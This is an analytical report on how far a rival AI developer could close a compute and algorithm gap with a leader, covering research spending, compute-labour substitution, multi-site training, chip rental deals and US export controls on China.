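Utilization of 40% is a generous assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. It assumes far less for reinforcement learning, because much of that time is spent generating the model's attempts. At 10% utilization, the leader's 145 days would become 579. These estimates don't apply to a rival that steals the weights.

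### What a follower can leave out

Developers spend only a small part of their research budgets on the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with less than 10% going to final training runs. Most of the rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and generating training data.

A rival that knew exactly which methods worked could make up for a much smaller budget, because it could skip the experiments and put all its compute into one training run. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's research budget would have had $500 million for that run, about as much as OpenAI spent on its own run.

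In practice, followers don't seem to skip most experiments by learning from others. MiniMax and Z.ai both disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 23% of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 12% of Z.ai's. MiniMax may have skipped some experiments, but Z.ai's share looks similar to OpenAI's. These estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share might be as low as 12% if its video models are excluded. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of computation is probably larger than their share of spending.

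If a rival had a tenth of the leader's total compute but shifted it as far toward training as MiniMax did, the leader would have about 4.2 times as much training compute. At today's pace, the rival would lag by 8 months instead of 12.6. But once the leader knows what works, it can also pause its experiments, put all its compute into one large run and restore its full tenfold advantage. A rival that gives up experiments also depends on the next leak for any further progress.

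### Do experiments need that many chips?

If the leaks stop, the rival has to run experiments to discover its own algorithms, because nobody can reliably tell from theory whether a change to a model will help. Researchers try an idea on a tiny model, fix the errors and test it again on a larger one, since an idea that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Only ideas that pass these tests go into an expensive run.

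How much compute algorithmic innovation takes is in dispute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many had needed very little. The inventors of the transformer, for example, ran their experiments on one machine with eight chips from 2016. A quarter of the innovations required almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those had to be tested on many chips at once. If nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s, researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations.

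However, the requirements are rising. Each year, the hardware used for a typical innovation roughly doubled and the number of operations grew 2.5-fold. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Excluding innovations that need almost no calculation, the median would take about 10^24 operations, which those chips could perform in a month at 40% utilization.

A tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 174,000 H100e. A rival with that much could easily run any one of these experiments. If it did nothing else, it could run about 170 of them at a time, while the leader could run 1,700. So the rival's problem would be the number of ideas it could test, and we can learn little about that from Barnett's method. He counted only experiments reported in papers about successful ideas. That leaves out failures, much of the later work to check that an idea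 holds up in large models, and the secret innovations of companies such as OpenAI. He acknowledges these gaps, but points out that researchers who were short of compute would have used it more carefully.

### Can more researchers replace more compute?

A rival short of chips might make up for the shortage with more or better researchers. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plenty of researchers can largely make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress even when the other is abundant. At zero, extra researchers add nothing to progress without extra compute.

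*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and the labs gave each employee far more of it. The size of that increase relative to the change in prices gives an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

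Their second model gives the opposite answer, with an elasticity of −0.10. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown so much. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A rival might have as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute. If the two inputs matter equally to begin with, the rival has 46% of the leader's research effort at an elasticity of 2.58 and 10% at an elasticity of zero.

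The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest almost the reverse. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. Their first estimate is also uncertain, because pricing compute another way lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

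Tom Davidson argues that compute is less of a bottleneck than it looks, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He is responding to an argument from Epoch AI, which borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing, where the inputs are workers and machines. If AI research worked the same way, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers with today's chips could make algorithms improve only about six times as fast as now. Davidson finds a limit below ten times implausible, because such researchers could choose better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from small models. Factories have no comparable options. He adds that the manufacturing studies cover modest changes in the number of workers, so they have little bearing on a workforce that grows a thousandfold or becomes much smarter.

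Davidson's best argument is that progress hasn't slowed even though the experiments that Whitfill and Wu's second model treats as essential have become scarcer. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments of nearly that size than it could ten years ago. The many researchers the labs hired in those years can't explain the continued progress, because with an elasticity near zero they would have been useless. However, experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like progress in algorithms came from using more compute, which would weaken Davidson's argument considerably.

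Davidson thinks limited compute would probably do little to slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but could well stop the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms improve at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

The AI Futures Project expects a tighter bottleneck. In its model, multiplying the talent available for AI research by 1,000, with every AI as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) derive this estimate in *Takeoff Forecast*, starting with researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. They estimate that this makes progress 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and raising them all to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then lower the result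 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and arrive at 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

Much of this is guesswork, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. Another of their methods gave a factor of 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The sevenfold figure rests partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers, who said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at about 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for the leading companies, whose research uses more compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecast eight months later and gives a lower estimate of how much AIs will help before they can automate all coding.

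Sceptics think forecasts of large speed-ups assume too much. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what it would take to make research 2,500 times as fast on the same chips. AIs might choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the compute for each. It describes any one of these as a remarkable achievement.

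The question was still open in late 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and suggests that labs ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress but does not model this.

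The elasticity affects how fast the leader can go on a fixed stock of chips, and how well a rival with human researchers can cope with having fewer. It matters less in a race between two superintelligent AIs. When AIs do the research, the researchers run on chips too, so a rival with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the researchers and a tenth of the experiments. It has no surplus of either to make up for a shortage of the other, so in Whitfill and Wu's equations its research effort is a tenth of the leader's, whatever the elasticity.

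A rival with a tenth of the research effort need not progress ten times more slowly, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, for example, the rival would move at 32% of the leader's speed. The polls suggest 40% of the leader's speed for a rival that is short only of compute, so one that also has fewer AI researchers should be slower than that. This assumes that both sides use equally good AIs. A rival that had to train its own on a smaller budget would have worse AI researchers as well as fewer of them.

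### When slower research widens the gap

A rival that does its own research doesn't necessarily fall further and further behind. Suppose nothing leaks and both developers' chips keep tripling every year. The rival's stock is always as large as the leader's was 25 months earlier, because that is how long it takes to grow tenfold. If it uses its chips in the same way and has similar researchers, it should make the same discoveries 25 months after the leader:

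*lag without any sharing = ln R ÷ ln g*

This 25-month lag is twice the lag with shared algorithms. The effective gap is also much larger, because 25 months of progress at today's pace amounts to a factor of 100, with chips and algorithms each contributing a factor of 10. But neither the lag nor the gap grows over time.

The gap widens if algorithms improve so fast that neither side has time to add many chips. The rival then never gets as many chips as the leader used to make its discoveries, so it can't repeat them as quickly. Suppose both have the same software on the day of a leak, nothing leaks afterwards, and the rival's research goes at 40% of the leader's speed. The rival needs two and a half years to do what the leader does in one, so its lag grows by 18 months for every year of the leader's progress. At a tenth of the leader's speed, the lag grows by nine years.

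The effect on relative strength depends on how fast the leader's algorithms improve. If they improve threefold in the year after the leak, a rival working at 40% of the leader's speed ends the year with algorithms about half as efficient as the leader's, and the effective gap grows from tenfold to 19-fold. If the leader's algorithms improve 1,000-fold, the rival's improve only 16-fold and the gap grows to 630-fold.

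These examples assume that new algorithms don't become harder to find. If they do, the leader reaches the hard ones first and slows down, and the gap in algorithms eventually levels off. If better AIs more than make up for the difficulty, the leader speeds up and the gap grows even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tentatively finds that this feedback from better AIs to faster research was getting stronger in 2026, but was still too weak for progress to keep accelerating on its own. At any stage, another complete leak of the algorithms would cut the gap back to tenfold, so the further the rival falls behind in research, the more it gains by stealing the results.

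## Could a rival gather enough chips in time?

A rival that learns how to build a superintelligence but has only a tenth of the leader's chips will try to get more. How soon extra chips would help depends partly on what leaked, because training a new model takes a great many chips working closely together, while running a stolen one doesn't.

### How many chips have to work together?

In each step of training, every chip processes a share of a large batch of text and works out how the model's weights should change. The chips then combine their results before the next step begins. Chips that each hold part of a large model also exchange partial results many times within each step. Slow links leave chips waiting for data, so developers put tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in one place.

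Copies of a finished model work independently. Erdil calculates that 100 linked H100s could run 213 copies of GPT-4. A rival with the weights of such a model could rent 1,000 of these groups in 1,000 different buildings and run 213,000 copies, as many as if all the chips were in one building. Reinforcement learning can be only partly spread out, because scattered chips could generate the model's attempts at problems, but updating the weights still takes a tightly linked cluster.

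The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers 500 systems. Performance grew this fast because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware cost also grew 1.9-fold and power use doubled. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of about 300 megawatts.

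Growth has been even faster since then. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the power record. In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Elsewhere, Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which would put it first.

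At this pace, a site with a tenth of today's record capacity would have held the record about two years ago. A rival with such a site could repeat the largest single-site training runs of late 2024, but the record keeps rising. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site alone will have 5.1 million H100e by the end of 2028, about as much as Google owned in total at the end of 2025.

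### Training at several sites

If the trends up to 2025 continued, the largest cluster in 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be a harder limit than chips or money, and suggest that companies may get around the power limit by spreading one training run over several locations.

Traffic between sites can slow training. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Over a link that carries a terabit per second, exchanging a full set of updates takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes 20 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips spend 44% of their time waiting. If the sites work separately for 100 steps before each exchange, the waiting falls below 1%. But each site then works mostly without the other's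 latest updates, so each calculation may improve the model less.

Companies are having mixed success with training across buildings and campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes this as a growing focus of the industry and points to Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled with delays in connecting Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away. An ageing network and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse.

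A rival that masters the technique could combine ten 100-megawatt sites instead of finding a gigawatt in one place. It could also use chips outside the 86 sites in Epoch AI's tracker, which held only about 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

But spreading a training run across several buildings doesn't reduce the computation required. A run that uses 100,000 H100s for 145 days in one building needs just as many chips in ten. If slow links between the buildings cut utilization from 40% to 30%, the run takes 193 days, or the rival needs a third more chips to finish on time.

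### Chips that already exist

The quickest way for a lab to get more compute for research is to move chips it already controls from other uses, such as serving customers, which can take days or weeks. In 2025, OpenAI could have roughly doubled its research compute by taking the half of its compute that served customers, but it would have lost most of its income. DeepMind used about 46% of Google's running chips. Google could have multiplied DeepMind's compute by 2.2 by giving it the rest, but would have had to shut down its recommendation systems and break its contracts with cloud customers.

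Renting is nearly as quick if someone has suitable chips to spare. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 its business grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company was badly short of compute. On May 6, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic was to have all of the site's capacity within the month. Epoch AI puts that capacity at about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

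SpaceX disclosed the full terms in filings for its stock market listing. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2, with a lower fee in the first two months. That is a little over $5 an hour per chip, and Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic was paying a large premium.

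The transfer could happen this quickly because the chips were already installed, had power, and were worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX. SpaceX had difficulty linking Colossus 1 to its other sites, which was a problem for training. Anthropic wanted the chips for inference, to serve its subscribers, and mixed chips and poor connections to other campuses matter much less for that.

The two companies soon expanded the arrangement. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available, which Anthropic expected in December. If the price per chip hadn't changed, that would pay for about 800,000 chips, though newer chips probably cost more. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was heading for 1.44 million chips in all, so Anthropic may have been renting about half of them.

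By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was sidelining internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). The rental market can therefore widen a gap between labs as easily as close it. The company with the best models earns the most from each chip, so it can pay the most for chips, and a lab that has fallen behind may make more money by renting out its chips than by using them to compete.

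A similar lease would help a weak rival a lot. Suppose the leader has OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e of end-2025 and the rival has 174,000. Leasing another 300,000 would reduce the leader's compute advantage from 10 times to 3.7 times. If the ratio stayed there, the time lag at today's pace of progress would fall from 12.6 months to about 7. To match the leader's compute, the rival would need about five such leases, from owners with no better use for their chips. Those owners would be harder to find if the superintelligence's software had leaked to them too.

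Rivals could also combine their computing power. At the end of 2025, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI together had about 4.4 million H100e, 2.5 times as much as OpenAI. Competition authorities usually take months to review a merger of large companies, but a contract to share chips can provide much of the same benefit in weeks.

Combining the fleets would be difficult because Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips need different software. Anthropic uses all three, and the system that distributes its work among them took "years of significant investment" to build, according to its prospectus, as described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Labs without such a system could adapt a model to each type of chip and run copies on all of them, but would struggle to use the combined fleet for one training run.

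A government could pool more compute than any of these labs has, but it would have to get most of it from companies. In the dataset of Pilz, Sanders and their co-authors, industry's share of global AI supercomputing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and about three quarters of the total was in the United States. If the United States also had three quarters of the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025, its government could in principle have assembled 12 million, about seven times OpenAI's compute. This estimate is rough because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

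Pooling would also make a big difference to a country with fewer chips. Dean estimated that Chinese users had 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024 but used only a fifth of it to develop advanced AI. The 14% may be too high, but if the fifth is right, a national project that took over all of that compute would have had five times as much as China's AI developers did, without any new chips.

No one knows how long this would take. A government with emergency powers could issue the order in a day, but its engineers would then have to move the software onto thousands of unfamiliar machines in many places. That might take weeks for running copies of the software and much longer for training. Companies might also fight the order in court, and the hospitals, banks and other customers who lost their AI services would complain.

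### New chips

Anyone who wants a larger share of AI chips without taking them from current users has to wait for factories to make more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, produces the processors on silicon wafers. It then uses a process called advanced packaging to join them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. SK Hynix makes about 60% of this memory, and its main competitors are Samsung and Micron.

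Dean expected packaging and memory to be the bottlenecks until the end of 2027. Factories might double their packaging and memory capacity every year, but newer designs are harder to make, so chip output would grow only about 1.65-fold a year. Wafers were not scarce, since AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. After 2027, Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow output growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Throughout, better designs would multiply computing capacity by a further 1.35 each year.

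In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would roughly double that year, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. Even so, the bottlenecks prevent anyone from greatly increasing total production at short notice, so a rival can get extra chips only if another buyer gets fewer.

A rich lab can sign compute contracts quickly, as The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes. Delivery is slower because the biggest buyers reserve capacity years ahead. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has ordered $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

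The chips also need a building and electricity. A rival with 174,000 H100e would need almost 1.6 million more to match OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If that added capacity were all GB200s, it would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power, comparable to the largest single site in the world. Colossus 2, the fastest of the gigawatt sites due in 2026, was aiming to reach that size within 12 months, according to Quartz (2026).

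Connecting a data center to the electricity grid can take longer than building it, so many developers plan to generate their own power. At least three of the seven sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use on-site gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned on-site gas capacity in the United States, enough to power 65% of American homes.

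Politics may cause further delays. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) that Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governor's election in November 2026, had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centers. It also reports that Deutsche Bank analysts warned SpaceX's construction in Texas could run late.

Once the building, power and chips are in place, installation is quick. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installing its hardware took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. A rival with a powered building and chips on the way could therefore expand almost at once, but one starting from an empty site would need about a year at best, even with a lot of money.

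### How much of a year's supply would a rival need?

The world had 16–20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that stock triples in a year, the world would add 32–40 million. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100e, or 4–5% of that addition, so the world would add the equivalent of OpenAI's fleet every 16 to 20 days on average.

A rich company could afford that many chips. Dean forecast a cost of about $20,000 per H100e in 2026. At that price, OpenAI's old fleet would cost $35 billion. Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

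But the leader would be buying chips too. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again in 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, OpenAI would have about 7 million H100e at the end of the year. The table shows how much compute a rival would have by then if it started with a tenth of OpenAI's compute and the new supply were 40 million H100e.

| What the rival buys in a year | Share of new supply | Rival's stock at the end | Compute ratio at the end |
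|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million H100e, enough to quadruple its own stock | 1.3% | 0.7 million | 10 |
| 1.7 million, the leader's whole fleet a year earlier | 4.4% | 1.9 million | 3.6 |
| 5.2 million, as much as the leader buys | 13% | 5.4 million | 1.3 |
| 6.8 million, enough to catch up | 17% | 7.0 million | 1 |

A rival that buys the leader's old fleet is about 11 months behind in compute, because it has slightly more than the leader had a year earlier. The leader still has 3.6 times as much as the rival. The rival will soon have enough compute to train the leader's older models, but it can't match what the leader is doing now.

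If the rival instead buys as many chips as the leader for a single year, it almost eliminates a tenfold advantage, because three quarters of the chips in a fleet that quadruples in a year are new. A lead in compute therefore lasts only as long as the leader keeps outbuying everyone else. This makes it a much weaker advantage than in an industry where equipment accumulates over decades.

But catching up this way takes a year, plus however long the rival waits for its orders to arrive. At the same rate, the world's stock of chips grows by only about a third in three months. If a software intelligence explosion is over in a few months, most new chips will arrive too late, and the rival will have to rely on existing chips it can take over, rent or share.

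### When the leader rents its chips

A leader that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, can also lose access to them, and some of the owners are competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could "prioritize their own compute needs". To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing capacity in data centers that other partners will set up and manage for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

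Anthropic's contracts with the three companies require it to spend about $270 billion by the mid-2030s, even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can end them only if a supplier seriously breaches them. By contrast, either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Musk wrote that the short term had been SpaceX's idea.

Losing SpaceX's chips would hurt Anthropic badly. At full capacity they will cost Anthropic $9.3 billion a quarter, while it spent $5.6 billion on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX will be able to give notice before Anthropic receives much of the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's chips.

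SpaceX might use the cancellation clause to raise the price. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that in a shortage, SpaceX could cancel the deal and offer Anthropic the same chips at two or three times the rent, and that Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause could also work against SpaceX, which would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap.

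A leader with a superintelligence could probably pay triple, so the bigger risk is an owner that won't rent to it at any price. An owner that had obtained the leader's software would have a strong motive to refuse, because each chip it took back would reduce the leader's compute and increase its own. Suppose the leader uses 1.2 million H100e, including 0.3 million rented from a rival that keeps 0.6 million for itself. The leader has twice the rival's compute. If the rival takes back its chips, each side has 0.9 million.

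Some owners would lose money by doing this. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and they could owe large damages for breaking a long contract. But these losses would be a weak deterrent to an owner that believed it was competing for control of a superintelligence, and a court would be unlikely to rule before the competition was over. A 90-day notice period might protect the leader better. If the leader's algorithms were improving 1,000-fold a year and didn't leak again, they would become more than five times as efficient before the leader had to give up the chips.

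## How far do export controls hold Chinese labs back?

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips from every lab in China. Chinese companies have perhaps a seventh to a fifth as much compute as American ones, yet their best models seem to be only about half a year behind.

### Which chips may China buy?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, imposed the main rules in October 2022. According to the Federal Register, the rules restricted sales of certain advanced chips and some chipmaking equipment, as well as sales for supercomputers. Nvidia then slightly modified its chips to stay within the limits and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes this to errors in the rules' technical specifications and says the modified chips enabled DeepSeek's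 rise.

BIS tightened the limits with rules that took effect in November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes these rules as closing loopholes. Since then, exporters have also needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS had to remind exporters of this requirement in May 2026. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

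BIS loosened the rules in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse a license for any of these chips, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and anything weaker. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that making them for China won't use factory capacity that American customers need, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for more powerful chips, such as the B200.

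Few H200s seem to be reaching China in late 2026, partly because of the Chinese government. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China even though it holds some licenses. The Chinese government, which wants companies to use domestic chips, has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 does as many operations per second as an H100, so those chips would match about a third of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 by that measure.

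### Renting the chips instead

For four years, the controls mainly restricted who could receive a chip and did little to restrict who could use it over the internet. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best processors could rent them in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in the region on chips they could not legally import. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls, so its paper is partisan.

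BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to any foreign data center that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS announced the rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when it was published in the Federal Register. Data centers that already provide such compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face export restrictions. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media.

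Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Sales to companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance of 12,000,000. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to only 750 H100s. A training run that uses 100,000 H100s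 for 145 days would take 53 years on 750.

Running a finished model is easier to hide than training one. By Erdil's figures, 750 H100s could run about 1,600 copies of GPT-4. A company with stolen weights could in principle rent that many chips from each of a hundred unconnected data centers. The rule counts sites as one if they share work and data as a unified whole, but independent copies don't need such close links.

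The first effects came quickly. Kok and her colleagues report that bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center meant to serve ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

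Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centers supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. If they lost all of it, their rivals' compute advantage would grow by a factor of 1.4. At today's pace of progress, that would put them about two months further behind. The loss would hurt a company that trains its best model abroad much more, and it would grow over time. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, had projected that Chinese firms' overseas compute would rise from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

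The rule also requires a license rather than imposing a ban, and BIS will judge applications case by case. BIS may not have wanted the rule, which its announcement says was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

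### How large is the gap in compute?

The AI Futures Project has estimated each country's share of the world's AI compute for 2024, and RAND has done so for early 2025. The newest estimates come from an Epoch AI report, which 何 (2026) summarises for a Taiwanese news site in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

| Estimate | United States | China | US compute ÷ Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
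| RAND, early 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |

RAND writes that the United States has "roughly 10 times more" compute, well above what its own percentages imply. Epoch AI used customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. It found that China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing capacity, so the average chip in China has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. The American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the gap was still growing.

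The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's separate figure of just over 5% for the end of 2025 covers only chips that Chinese companies owned and excludes smuggled ones. None of the figures for chip ownership include chips that Chinese companies rent. If the 10% in the table also excludes rented chips, and these make up 30% of what Chinese firms use, the firms have access to about 14% of the world's compute. The American total would then be about five times as large, which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024.

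Wang's and IFP's figures together suggest a much wider gap. If 1 million H100e abroad is 30% of the total, all Chinese firms together have about 3.3 million H100e at the end of 2026. OpenAI alone would have about 7 million if it quadrupled its compute again this year. These two estimates come from different organisations and may not be comparable, but they are a reason to treat a fivefold gap as the low end.

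### How much of the gap comes from the controls?

Chinese companies would have less compute even without export controls, because they spend less. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and says that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies were getting about 6.4 times as much compute. Without the controls, the same spending would have left a fourfold gap. By this reckoning, the controls add less than three months to Chinese labs' lag at today's pace.

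That is probably too low, since Chinese companies might spend far more if they could freely buy the best chips. IFP's projections for 2026, summarised in the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, allow for this. With no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China during the year. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed sales of one of Nvidia's better recent chips, only about twice as much. The ratio falls partly because each chip that goes to China is one that an American company can't have.

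A drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lag by about nine months. The full effect would take a year or two, because IFP's ratios describe new chips and both countries already have large stocks. The controls could therefore plausibly account for anywhere from under three months of lag to perhaps nine. The higher figure assumes that Beijing would let the chips in, which its treatment of the 600,000 H200s makes doubtful.

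### Smuggling

Nanos and colleagues report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1 million chips if they were all H100s, or the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s if they were all GB200s. Either total is comparable to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

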